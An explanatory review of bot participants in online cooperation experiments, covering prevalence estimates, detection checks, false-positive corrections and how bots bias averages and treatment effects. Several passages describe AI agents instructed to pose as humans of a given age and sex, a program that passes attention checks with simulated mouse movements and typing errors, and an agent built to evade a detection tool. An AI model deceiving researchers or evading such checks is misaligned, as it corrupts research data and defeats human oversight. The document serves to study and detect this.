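# Bot participants in online behavioural experiments: how they distort cooperation data and how researchers can detect them

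## Cooperation games played online, and what counts as a bot

Economists and psychologists study cooperation by paying people to play games in which each player's choice affects everyone's earnings. They measure how much money players give up to benefit the group, and how that amount changes with the rules. These experiments developed in university laboratories, usually with students as players. Many now run in players' web browsers, and researchers recruit the players through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people complete short tasks for pay.

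A researcher who runs a cooperation game online never meets the players and sees only an account number and a series of clicks for each one. A computer program can produce clicks too. If some of the players are programs, the data mix human and machine behaviour. Players in a group also respond to one another, so a program can change how the people in its group behave.

### The public goods game and its relatives

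In the linear public goods game each player receives some points and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members of the group, whatever each of them put in. A common version has four players with 20 points each and a pot that grows by a factor of 1.6. One contributed point therefore becomes 1.6 points, of which each player gets a quarter, 0.4. Economists call this 0.4 the marginal per-capita return: what every member of the group, the contributor included, gets from one point in the pot. A player *i* who contributes $c_i$ points earns

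$$E_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

Suppose Anna contributes 20 points, Ben and Carla 10 each, and Dan nothing. The pot of 40 points grows to 64, and each player receives 16. Anna ends the round with 16 points, Ben and Carla with 26 each, and Dan with 36. If Dan had contributed all 20 of his points, each player would have received 24 from the pot, so Dan would have ended with 12 points fewer and the other three with 8 more each.

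Whatever the others do, a player who contributes a point gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so in a single round a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. Each player ends with 20 if all four contribute nothing, and with 32 if all four contribute everything. Individual and group interests conflict only while the marginal per-capita return is between 1/4 (one divided by the number of players) and 1. Below 1/4, contributing reduces the group's total earnings, and above 1, it also increases the contributor's own earnings.

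People contribute a good deal more when this return is higher. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, had 648 MTurk participants play ten rounds in groups of three, with new partners every round, under twelve different returns. At the lowest return, 0.367, average contributions fell from 38% of the endowment to 17% over the ten rounds. At the highest, 0.833, they fell only from 68% to 61%. Because the normal human contribution rate depends on the rules of the game, researchers can't use a single rate to check a suspicious sample.

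Two simpler games are often used alongside this one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another person, who has no say.

Researchers measure cooperation by the mean contribution, which is the average number of points players put in, sometimes expressed as a share of the endowment. In games with a yes-or-no choice, they use the cooperation rate, the fraction of choices that are cooperative. In games with several rounds, contributions usually start fairly high and fall, so researchers also track the decline. They also estimate how strongly a player's contribution follows what the others gave in the previous round. People who give more when others give more are called conditional cooperators.

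### How a game runs online

The researcher posts a listing on the platform with a short description, an expected duration and a flat fee. People who accept it go to the researcher's software, read the instructions and answer questions that test whether they understood the rules. Those who pass enter a waiting room. Once enough people have arrived, the software forms a group and starts the first round. After each round the players see what the others contributed, and at the end the platform pays them the flat fee plus a bonus based on the points they earned.

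Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, tested whether online results match laboratory results. They ran the four-player game described above, with the same screens and instructions, on 248 MTurk workers and on 72 people in laboratories at Harvard and Yale. Groups stayed together for ten ordinary rounds. In ten further rounds, players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings, an option experimenters call punishment. The online players earned $6.69 on average for 28 minutes.

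| | Laboratory (18 groups) | Online (62 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution, round 1 | 11.04 | 15.00 |
| Mean contribution, round 10 | 4.63 | 7.85 |
| Mean contribution, rounds 1–10 | 8.30 | 12.52 |
| Estimated change per round | −0.90 | −1.07 |
| Response to the others' previous average | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Mean contribution, rounds 11–20 (with punishment) | 16.26 | 17.15 |

The online players contributed about 50% more than the laboratory players in the ordinary rounds, and their higher average age explained only part of the gap. Contributions fell at similar rates in both samples, and punishment raised them in both. The response figures come from a regression that accounts for contributions having a minimum of zero. One extra point in the other members' previous average went with roughly one extra point from the player. Arechar and colleagues took this as evidence that online decisions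 were no more random than those in the laboratory, and it is evidence against large numbers of random clickers in the groups they analysed.

The two samples differed in both setting and the kind of people, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of playing at home from the effect of being an MTurk worker. It also predates chatbots. Still, a four-point gap between two samples that played by the same rules suggests that an odd average alone is weak evidence of bots.

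Dropout was the larger practical problem. Eighty-four of the people who started playing online (18%) left before the end, and because they were spread across groups, only 53% of groups finished with all four members. The figures in the table cover complete groups only. Players left most often in the first round of each half, after the longest waits, and were much more likely to leave if a group member had just done so. But Arechar and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on the condition, on earnings or on how much the player had contributed relative to the group. This is reassuring, because the remaining groups would have distorted the results if the people leaving had been mainly free riders or disappointed cooperators.

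When a player dropped out, Arechar and colleagues told the others and let them continue in a smaller group. This changes the game, because with three players the 1.6 multiplier gives each a return of 0.53 per point instead of 0.4. Other researchers have had the computer replace the missing player with random or repeated decisions. Arechar and colleagues avoided this because the remaining people would be reacting partly to a machine, and because even players in intact groups could no longer be sure that the decisions on their screens were real. Both concerns also apply to bots that the researcher did not introduce, but in that case nobody knows which groups contain them.

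### Bot participants and their neighbours

A bot participant is an automated program that takes a participant's place in a study without the researcher's knowledge. In these games, taking a participant's place means both choosing the contribution and entering it. Most of the confusion in this area comes from cases where the researcher knows about the program, or where an undisclosed program does only part of the participant's job.

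Scripted bots, the older kind, follow fixed rules or answer at random without using a language model. One might enter 10 points every round, or a random number between 0 and 20. A script built to click through ordinary questionnaires would probably get stuck on the comprehension questions of a public goods game, but a script built for that game would get past them.

The newer kind is the AI agent, in which a large language model reads the study pages and makes and enters the decisions. As Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, an agent joins a language model to a framework, which is software that controls a web browser. The framework gives the model a representation of each page, the model returns clicking and typing commands, and the framework carries them out. The team sent nine such combinations through a survey on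 attitudes to AI, 40 times each, with instructions to pose as a human of a given age and sex. All nine worked through it without human help, including the free-text questions. Three of them ran entirely on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

That survey ran on oTree, software that researchers also use for economic games, so the platform itself doesn't keep agents out. But the survey had no waiting room, other players or feedback between rounds. Some agents might also be too slow for a live game. The fastest agent finished the survey in a median of 69 seconds and the slowest took more than ten minutes, whereas van den Berg and colleagues gave their players 20 seconds per decision after the first two rounds. Relying on time limits to exclude agents would be unwise, though, because typing one number between 0 and 20 is much less work than writing a paragraph.

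There is a large middle ground between the agent and the unaided human. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two variants. In partial mediation, participants use a language model to help produce their answers, for example to translate the instructions, polish their writing, save effort, or get advice on how to earn the most. They may paste the instructions into a chatbot or let an assistant read their screen. In full delegation, they hand the entire study to an agent that gives consent, reads, decides and submits. The framework's third variant, in which people behave differently merely because they expect language models to be around, is separate from bots because no program takes part. The paper places mediation and delegation on a continuum with "no clear cutoffs" between levels of involvement.

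In cooperation games, the kind of AI help a participant gets matters more than the amount. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, distinguishes AI use that shapes the response process from AI use that shapes only how the response is expressed. In a questionnaire with essay answers, a participant can use AI to word opinions that are their own. In a public goods game, the response is a number, so there is almost no wording to improve. A chatbot that translates the instructions leaves the decision to the participant, but one that recommends a number supplies the decision the experiment was meant to measure.

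Participants also ask chatbots for advice on tasks other than writing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to records of the studies those workers had completed. About half of the submissions where ChatGPT had helped involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had exchanged just one message with the chatbot, which suggests help with a particular question rather than with the whole study. In a ten-round game, though, a player could ask once how to maximise earnings and apply the answer in every round.

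Careless and fraudulent humans are a separate group. A careless player enters 10 every round without reading the instructions. A fraudulent one lies about living in the United States to get into a study, or opens two browsers and plays as two members of the same group. These people can enter exactly the same numbers as a scripted bot, and researchers have often blamed bots for the bad data they produce. "It's not bots, it's humans," the researcher Litman said in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, after more than ten years of looking into bad online data. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Sulik, another researcher in the article, blames much careless answering on frustrating, boring surveys. A shorter, clearer game would help with bored players but wouldn't stop a script.

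Planted bots do not count as bot participants, because the researchers put them into the game and know which seat each one holds and what it does. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, sort studies that use them by where the technology comes from. In some studies the AI is only a label and no program exists. In others the researchers build a program for the experiment, anything from a simple rule to an agent trained by trial and error. The rest use a commercial system such as ChatGPT, either in a controlled setting or where people would normally encounter it. Planted bots are a legitimate research tool and provide much of the best evidence on how an unknown bot would affect a group, but they do not contaminate the data as a bot participant does.

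| Case | What chooses the contribution | What enters it | Researcher knows? | Bot participant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Fixed rule or random draw | Program | No | Yes |
| AI agent | Language model | Program | No | Yes |
| Person who follows a chatbot's advice | Language model | Person | No | No |
| Person who uses a chatbot to translate | Person | Person | No | No |
| Careless or fraudulent human | Person | Person | No | No |
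| Planted bot | Rule or model the researcher picked | Program | Yes | No |

### Hard cases

The third row of that table covers the most awkward case, someone who pastes every round into a chatbot and clicks whatever it recommends. By the definition, this is a person under heavy partial mediation, not a bot. Yet the model chooses the contributions, and they distort an average as much as an agent's would. The distinction is still useful in practice because the advice-follower moves the mouse by hand and can pass an identity check. Tests of how someone uses a browser will therefore clear them, whereas tests of decisions might catch both advice-followers and bots. The person can also overrule the advice at any moment. Sehgal and colleagues could read what ChatGPT had told their workers but could not verify whether the workers had used it, and a researcher who sees only the final number knows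 even less. When interpreting the data, it is sensible to treat pure advice-following as equivalent to a bot, but an estimate of how many bots took part should leave it out or at least report it separately.

In the reverse case, an agent calls its owner for help. Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. Rilla and colleagues note in their framework that agents are designed to let a human take over temporarily when they meet such a barrier. If the owner solves the puzzle and the agent then plays all ten rounds, the human has done nothing the experiment measures, so this is still full delegation and the participant is still a bot. A solved CAPTCHA is therefore evidence of a human at one moment only. Likewise, if a person answers the comprehension questions and then leaves the game to an agent, the participant is a bot from the first round the agent plays.

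Finally, software can make decisions on behalf of human participants. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, the software entered a random contribution when a player missed the time limit, which happened in 1.4% of cases. For that decision, a scripted bot in effect replaced the player, and the other two players saw its contribution in the round's results. This does not count as a bot participant, because the researchers wrote the rule and could separate the random entries from the 5,921 decisions that players made in time. However, they could not remove any effect the random contributions had on the players who saw them.

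## How common bots are among online participants

Researchers were blaming bots for bad online data well before chatbots could complete a study. *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, a post by Moss for the recruitment company CloudResearch, traces the problem to a "bot scare" on MTurk in 2018. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Webb and Tangney judged in 2022 that fewer than 3% of the questionnaire responses in their MTurk sample came from humans, and they attributed the rest to bots.

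Webb and Tangney's figure depends heavily on how they counted. They skipped the basic quality checks that researchers normally run first, kept people who had quit partway, and treated a failed attention check as the sign of a bot. An attention check is a question that only tests whether someone is reading, such as an instruction to tick "strongly agree". In a 2024 rebuttal, Sulik objected that humans fail such checks at similar rates. He estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

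*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, run over five years on MTurk, Lucid and other platforms, that traced most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. Litman, one of the team, told the Association for Psychological Science that 96% of the problem respondents, when shown a picture of an eggplant, used the Indian-English name, "brinjal". They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people tend to. When the team invited suspicious accounts to video interviews, people turned up.

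A video interview proves that a person holds the account, but not that the person filled in the survey. The brinjal and Everest results suggest that people did, because a script that picks options at random would produce neither. They would be weaker evidence against a language model, which can pick up human habits from text. But the team collected these data between 2018 and 2023, before agents that operate a web browser were widely available. Their work is good evidence about what the "bots" of 2018 mostly were, but it can't show how many AI agents take part in studies now.

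### Four measurements from 2026

The most direct search for AI agents is by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions from 10 platforms. Their main tool was an automated check of each respondent's browser environment for signs such as automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools and navigation patterns, according to Verasight (2026), a survey firm whose respondents were in the study. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform, which is at most about four people in a condition of about 400.

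Even the MTurk cases probably weren't AI agents. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and understood little, whereas three chatbots that Gordon and colleagues gave the same survey beat the human respondents on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that the flagged accounts looked more like older scripted bots.

Prolific has a large stake in this result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company funded the study and built the check, that two of the authors work there, and that a third used to advise it. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has also promised to pay researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. The study found agents almost as rare on competing platforms as on Prolific, which counts against a simple bias in Prolific's favour. But every company that sells access to online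 participants benefits from a finding that agents are rare.

The result is only as reliable as the check. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a pilot test in which five agents, including one that Prolific's engineers had built to avoid detection, each took a survey 25 times. The check flagged all 125 agent runs and none of the roughly 125 human participants, who were Prolific users with top approval ratings. This is a strong result, but the sample is small, and zero false alarms among 125 people is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who also studies agents, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific hasn't let them test the tool.

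Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got much higher figures. They developed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents running under various prompts, and put the tests into surveys on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% to 41% across platforms, and was about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. Of the humans who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. The team also showed that undetected agents can change a survey's results.

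Two other teams measured how often human participants got help from AI, not how common bots were. Sehgal and colleagues, whose work on 408 weekly ChatGPT users is described in the previous section, checked 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 Prolific studies between December 2022 and February 2026. They looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a study was open and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It was judged to have contributed to 7,100 submissions (1.00%), and this share did not detectably rise over the period. Only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message, so a broader definition of assistance could not have raised the figure much.

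Twenty-one of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls to 0.40%. The share of assisted answers in any one study could therefore depend a good deal on whether a few heavy users join.

The 1% figure could be too low or too high. Three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and about 63% of the Prolific workers they surveyed separately reported using it that often. The method would also probably miss agents, because a program that runs outside ChatGPT leaves nothing in a ChatGPT history, and a worker who had let an agent do their studies would have had little reason to donate evidence of it.

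For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people, split across five conditions, about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. In the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They flagged 2% in a ten-minute version on Prolific and none in a version that asked people not to use AI. The groups were small. The 8% was four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin saw no browser agents and could not independently verify who had used AI.

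| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as bots by a browser check | 1% or fewer | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents failing tests for AI agents | 6% | 40% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents suspected of using AI for written answers | 8% | 83.7% |

### Why the figures disagree

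Much of the disagreement between these estimates arises because they measure different things. On Prolific, it could be true at the same time that almost nobody runs an agent, that one person in twelve uses a chatbot to write an answer about drones, and that chatbots contribute to one submission in a hundred overall.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether researchers count workers or submissions. Of the workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues read, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but on only 1% of their submissions. In the paper's separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted ever using AI on a study. A second group reported only how many statements on a list were true, which hid each person's answer about AI, and this method gave an estimate of 14%.

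Estimates are higher for tasks that require written answers. Xu and Malkin's flags depend heavily on pasted text, and their paper cites estimates that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise a text. Lin puts reported use in text-heavy online work at close to a third. In one pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, which is an upper limit on AI help in a study of that kind. High rates in writing tasks are weak evidence about public goods games, where nobody needs to paste an answer. A count of pasted text would also miss a player who asked a chatbot what to contribute.

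The measured share of bad respondents can depend as much on the screening method as on the platform. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that no single screening method reliably solves the problem. The Pew Research Center, which published the report, screened the same 11,114 respondents in three ways. Trap questions removed 18%, an automated prescreening system removed 48%, and matching people to voter registration records removed 64%. The last group surely included many real adults who aren't registered or whose details didn't match. None of these figures is an estimate of the share of bots, because all three methods also remove humans.

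Despite these differences, MTurk did worse than Prolific in all three studies that covered both platforms, by a factor of at least six. A researcher choosing where to recruit can rely on that gap more than on any of the individual percentages. Xu and Malkin also found that 41% of their MTurk participants had nearly the same internet address as other participants, which suggests coordinated accounts.

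None of the four teams studied a live game with other players. Applying their figures to cooperation experiments means assuming that waiting rooms and time limits do not affect the share of bots.

### Correcting a flagged share for false alarms

A test that flags 6% of participants has not found that 6% are bots, because every test makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the fraction of bots that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of humans that it wrongly flags. If the bot share is π, the flagged participants are a mixture of caught bots and unlucky humans:

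$$\text{flagged share} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Solving for π gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues' tests flagged 6% of Prolific participants as bots, and their false-positive rate among in-person participants was 2.4%. If that false-positive rate also holds on Prolific and the tests catch 95% of bots, the estimated share of bots is (0.06 − 0.024) / (0.95 − 0.024), or about 3.9%. A sample of 1,000 participants would then contain 39 bots, of whom the tests would flag 37, and 961 humans, of whom they would flag 23. More than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

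The 95% is an assumption, so it is worth seeing what happens when it, or the false-positive rate, is wrong.

| Flagged share | Sensitivity 95%, false positives 2.4% | Sensitivity 95%, false positives 5% | Sensitivity 60%, false positives 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Prolific) | 3.9% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| 10% (CloudResearch) | 8.2% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| 40% (MTurk) | 40.6% | 38.9% | 65.3% |

When few people fail the test, the estimated bot share depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising that rate from 2.4% to 5% cuts the Prolific estimate by almost three quarters, and at 6% the estimate is zero. When many people fail, the estimate depends mostly on the test's sensitivity. The formula can also return a negative number if a test flags fewer participants than its false-positive rate predicts. In that case, the bot share is probably close to zero, or the false-positive rate may have been measured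 in people unlike the study's participants.

That last possibility is a concern for the 2.4%. People who take a test in person know that someone is nearby, and they have few distractions. Online participants may be on a phone, using a screen reader or a translation tool, or half watching television. They may be older, or less fluent in English. Some are the careless or fraudulent people that Jaffe and colleagues described, and others have a chatbot open in another tab. Any of these people might fail a test that an attentive visitor to a laboratory would pass. If they do, the in-person failure rate is too low for online participants, and the corrected bot share is too high. The corrected share could also be too low, if experienced online workers handle unfamiliar tasks better than first-time laboratory visitors do.

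This problem is probably worst on MTurk. Zhang and colleagues' 40% estimate there may include many human fraudsters, and correcting it with a false-positive rate measured on well-behaved volunteers would not remove them. Gordon and colleagues' browser check is less affected because it examines software more than answers. This difference may explain part of the gap between the 11–16% and 40% estimates for MTurk.

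A low flagged share, unlike a high one, shows that a check rarely flags humans, provided nearly all of the sample is human. If a check flags 1% of such a sample, its false-positive rate there can't be much above 1%, because that 1% includes any humans flagged by mistake. The check could still miss many agents unlike the five in the pilot test, and field data wouldn't reveal this unless they included known bots.

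### Do agents threaten online research?

The best-known warning comes from Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The alarm that followed it rests on an argument with three steps:

1. AI agents can complete online studies without the usual checks catching them.
2. Running agents earns more than it costs.
3. People therefore already run them in large numbers.

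Westwood argues that AI agents can commit survey fraud and that such fraud is profitable. He is more cautious about how common it is than many who have raised the alarm. He thinks it is happening, but acknowledges that nobody has measured it precisely and does not claim that agents dominate survey panels.

Westwood built a program that reads each survey page, passes the questions to a language model with an invented age, income and education, and enters the answers with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the part that operates the browser. The 99.8% pass rate therefore shows that a language model can answer the checks, but it is weaker evidence that the program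 would get past software that tracks the mouse. The agents in the previous section, which completed a whole oTree survey on their own, provide some of the missing evidence.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that agents can do this but deny that it is enough for them to operate in managed panels. They distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when its owner gives it a link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel with no human involved. Westwood demonstrated the second. To earn money repeatedly on Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would also need an account with a credible history, and it would have to get past device checks and avoid being exposed by comparisons with thousands of other accounts. Litman considers this much harder than completing a survey from a link.

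This objection is sound, but it doesn't cover a person with a genuine, verified account who hands the study to an agent. Westwood also points out that accounts are for sale, and Litman's own team found people trading MTurk worker numbers on Facebook. An agent using such an account would have a human's history, so the platform would have to notice the change in behaviour to detect it.

Rothschild and colleagues also complain that others cannot validate Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. This seems overstated, since in the October 2025 manuscript he offers the code for generating and analysing the responses and holds back only the scripts that submit them to a live survey, to prevent misuse. Their criticism of a later reply by Westwood and Frederick, which put AI contamination at 4.4%, is harder to answer. They say that the pair didn't provide the questionnaire, sampling method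 or analysis, and apparently hadn't used the standard measures against AI use. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that those measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

Westwood estimates that an agent can complete a typical survey for about $0.05, while the survey pays around $1.50. One research group suspected bots in their own Prolific data because of odd response times. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) showed that results from people tested offline on a similar task did not support this suspicion. He also argued that behavioural experiments differ from questionnaires, and that nobody would recover the cost of developing a bot for one particular task. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group dropped the claim about their data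 but showed on video that bots made by prompting alone, without custom programming, could perform three typical experimental tasks.

Development cost is therefore largely no longer an obstacle. That leaves the cost of obtaining accounts and the risk of losing them, and the available evidence suggests that punishment is rare. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Those submissions came from people using a chatbot, and platforms may well treat agents more harshly. Cooperation games could be a better target than surveys, since they often pay more and agents lose almost nothing by waiting a long time for other players. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered an experiment with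 about 4,000 participants that varies base pay, bonuses and penalties for using AI. It runs until the end of December 2026 and should show whether money has the effect assumed here.

The argument about bots is weakest on how common they are. Sulik's objection that something can be possible without being common is hard to answer, and a browser check by Gordon and colleagues found almost no agents outside MTurk. Westwood replies that good agents escape detection, so nobody will be able to measure the problem exactly. He is right that flagging few participants can't prove there are no agents. But his reply would fit any result, including one where there are no agents, so it isn't evidence that there are many.

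Based on 2026 data, researchers running a cooperation experiment on Prolific or a similar platform can plan for a bot share of zero to about 4%. On MTurk, 10% to 40% is plausible, though much of that may be scripts and human fraudsters. These figures could soon be out of date. Gordon, who thinks that agents are rare today, told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

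Rothschild and colleagues call for a more direct test, in which researchers try to keep agents running inside real panels, under the platforms' own scrutiny, and see how long they last. This would measure the sensitivity of the platforms' defences to agents that someone is actively trying to hide. The correction above uses an assumed value for that sensitivity.

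## What bots do to an average and to a treatment effect

Zhang and colleagues showed that undetected agents can change a survey's results. In a cooperation game, the effect of bots on the results depends on how many there are, what they enter, and whether they react to the conditions the researcher is comparing.

The effect of bots on the results is easiest to calculate when participants decide alone, or decide once without first learning anything about the others, as in dictator games and single-round public goods games. Nobody in these games sees a bot's choice before making their own, so the bot adds a number to the data but can't change what the humans do. In games with several rounds, bots can also influence the people in their group, which the next section covers.

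### Averages

If a fraction π of the participants are bots, the average in the data is a weighted average of the two kinds of player:

$$\text{observed mean} = (1-\pi)\,\mu_H + \pi\,\mu_B,$$

where $\mu_H$ is the humans' average contribution and $\mu_B$ is the bots'. Subtracting the human mean gives the error, $\pi(\mu_B - \mu_H)$. It is small if there are few bots or if the bots happen to contribute about as much as the humans.

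Suppose the humans give 8 of their 20 points on average, and 20% of the participants are scripted bots that pick a random number between 0 and 20. The bots average 10, so the observed mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4. If the bots always entered 20, it would be 10.4, and if they always entered 0, it would be 6.4. If they always entered 8, the mean would still be 8, so a normal average doesn't prove that the participants are human.

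In a game with a yes-or-no choice, a bot that chooses at random cooperates half the time, which pulls the measured cooperation rate towards 50%. If 20% of participants are such bots, a human cooperation rate of 20% is measured as 26%, and a human rate of 80% is measured as 74%.

Bots can also distort comparisons between platforms. If 20% of the humans on each of two platforms cooperate, but 4% of one sample and 40% of the other are bots that choose at random, the observed cooperation rates are 21% and 32%. A researcher could easily mistake this gap for a difference in how cooperative Prolific and MTurk workers are.

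### Bots that ignore the treatment

Most experiments compare two conditions, and the treatment effect is the difference between their averages. If the bot share is the same in both conditions, the formula for the mean applies to each, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{observed effect} = (1-\pi)\,\tau_H + \pi\,\tau_B,$$

where $\tau_H$ is the effect on humans and $\tau_B$ is the effect on bots.

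A random bot plays the same way in both conditions, so the treatment has no effect on it. Suppose humans give an average of 8 points in the control and 11 in the treatment, while random bots average 10 in both. If 20% of participants are random bots, the averages become 8.4 and 10.8, and the measured effect falls from 3 points to 2.4. This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation.

The smaller effect is harder to detect. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the variance of the contributions divided by the square of the effect. If the variance stays the same, the sample must grow by a factor of $1/(1-\pi)^2$, which is 1.56 for a bot share of 20%. Without the extra participants, a study that would have had an 80% chance of detecting the true effect has a chance of only about 61% at that bot share.

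| Bot share | Observed effect when the true effect is 3 | Sample needed, relative to no bots |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.88 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| 40% | 1.80 | 2.78 |

Bots usually change the variance too, by an amount that depends on how varied their choices are. If human contributions have a standard deviation of 6 points, random bots hardly alter the variance, and the factor for a 20% share rises only from 1.56 to 1.59. Bots that always enter 10 shrink the effect just as much but make the data less noisy, so the factor falls to 1.27.

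If all bots behaved like this, researchers would miss some real effects and underestimate others, but they would not find effects where there were none. However, bots can create false effects if they react to the treatment or if one condition contains more of them than the other.

### Bots that react to the treatment

An AI agent reads the instructions, so it may react to a change in them. Suppose again that the true effect on humans is 3 points and 20% of the participants are bots. If the treatment raises the bots' contributions by 10 points, the observed effect is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, almost 50% larger than the true one. If the treatment lowers their contributions by 12 points, the observed effect is zero, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the treatment does nothing. If it lowers them by more than 12 points, the observed effect has the wrong sign.

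This damage is limited because no bot can change its contribution by more than 20 points. The observed effect can have the wrong sign only if the true effect is smaller than $20\pi/(1-\pi)$ points. With a bot share of 4%, the upper end of the range suggested above for Prolific, this threshold is 0.83 points. With 20% it is 5 points, and with 40% it is 13.3. The sign of a 3-point effect measured on Prolific is therefore fairly safe even if the agents distort the effect as much as possible, but the sign of a half-point effect isn't.

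### Unequal bot shares

Bots can also create a false effect when neither humans nor bots react to the treatment. Suppose humans give 6 points in both conditions and bots give 16, but bots make up 5% of the control condition and 25% of the treatment condition. The average is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 16 = 6.5 in the control condition and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 16 = 8.5 in the treatment condition, so the treatment appears to raise contributions by 2 points. The false effect is the difference in bot shares multiplied by the difference between the bot and human means, here 0.2 × 10 = 2. A larger sample makes the false effect look more certain.

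Random assignment should give both conditions about the same share of bots at the start, but the shares can become unequal if one condition loses more humans than the other. Suppose both conditions start with 20% bots, and the treatment has harder comprehension questions that a quarter of the humans fail and no bot does. Of every 100 participants assigned to the treatment, 20 bots and 60 humans remain, so the bot share is now 25%. With the averages above, this creates a false effect of half a point. A long wait or boring instructions in one condition could do the same by making humans quit while the bots stay. Researchers who run the conditions on different days or recruit for them from different platforms can't expect equal shares even at the start.

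### Attenuation before AI agents

Two teams measured how much bad respondents shrank real treatment effects on MTurk in the years before AI agents. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, ran a study with 576 respondents in August 2018. They flagged 96 of them (16.7%) because their IP addresses were outside the United States or belonged to services that hide a user's location. All respondents read short descriptions of six fictional people and rated them. The descriptions came in nine treatment versions and a control version.

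For each one-point increase in the treatment effect among unflagged respondents, the effect rose by only 0.284 points among flagged respondents and by 0.871 points in the full sample. Including the flagged respondents therefore shrank the effects by about 13%. The mixture formula predicts nearly the same full-sample figure: 0.833 × 1 + 0.167 × 0.284 = 0.88. Kennedy and colleagues would have reached nearly the same conclusions with or without the flagged respondents.

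Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, found a larger reduction. In June 2020 they told 1,503 respondents about small falls in unemployment and inflation, crediting either Barack Obama or the Republicans in Congress. Unflagged respondents rated the fall in unemployment 12.5 points better, on a 100-point scale, when their own party got the credit. The difference was 5.3 points among the 579 respondents flagged for suspicious internet addresses or implausible answers. Including the flagged respondents shrank the effect by 28%, averaged over both economic measures. The paper's abstract gives a range of roughly 10% to 30%.

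In both studies the flagged respondents still reacted a little to the treatments, so they shrank the effects less than random clickers would have. If they had ignored the treatments completely, the effects would have shrunk by 17% in the first study and 39% in the second.

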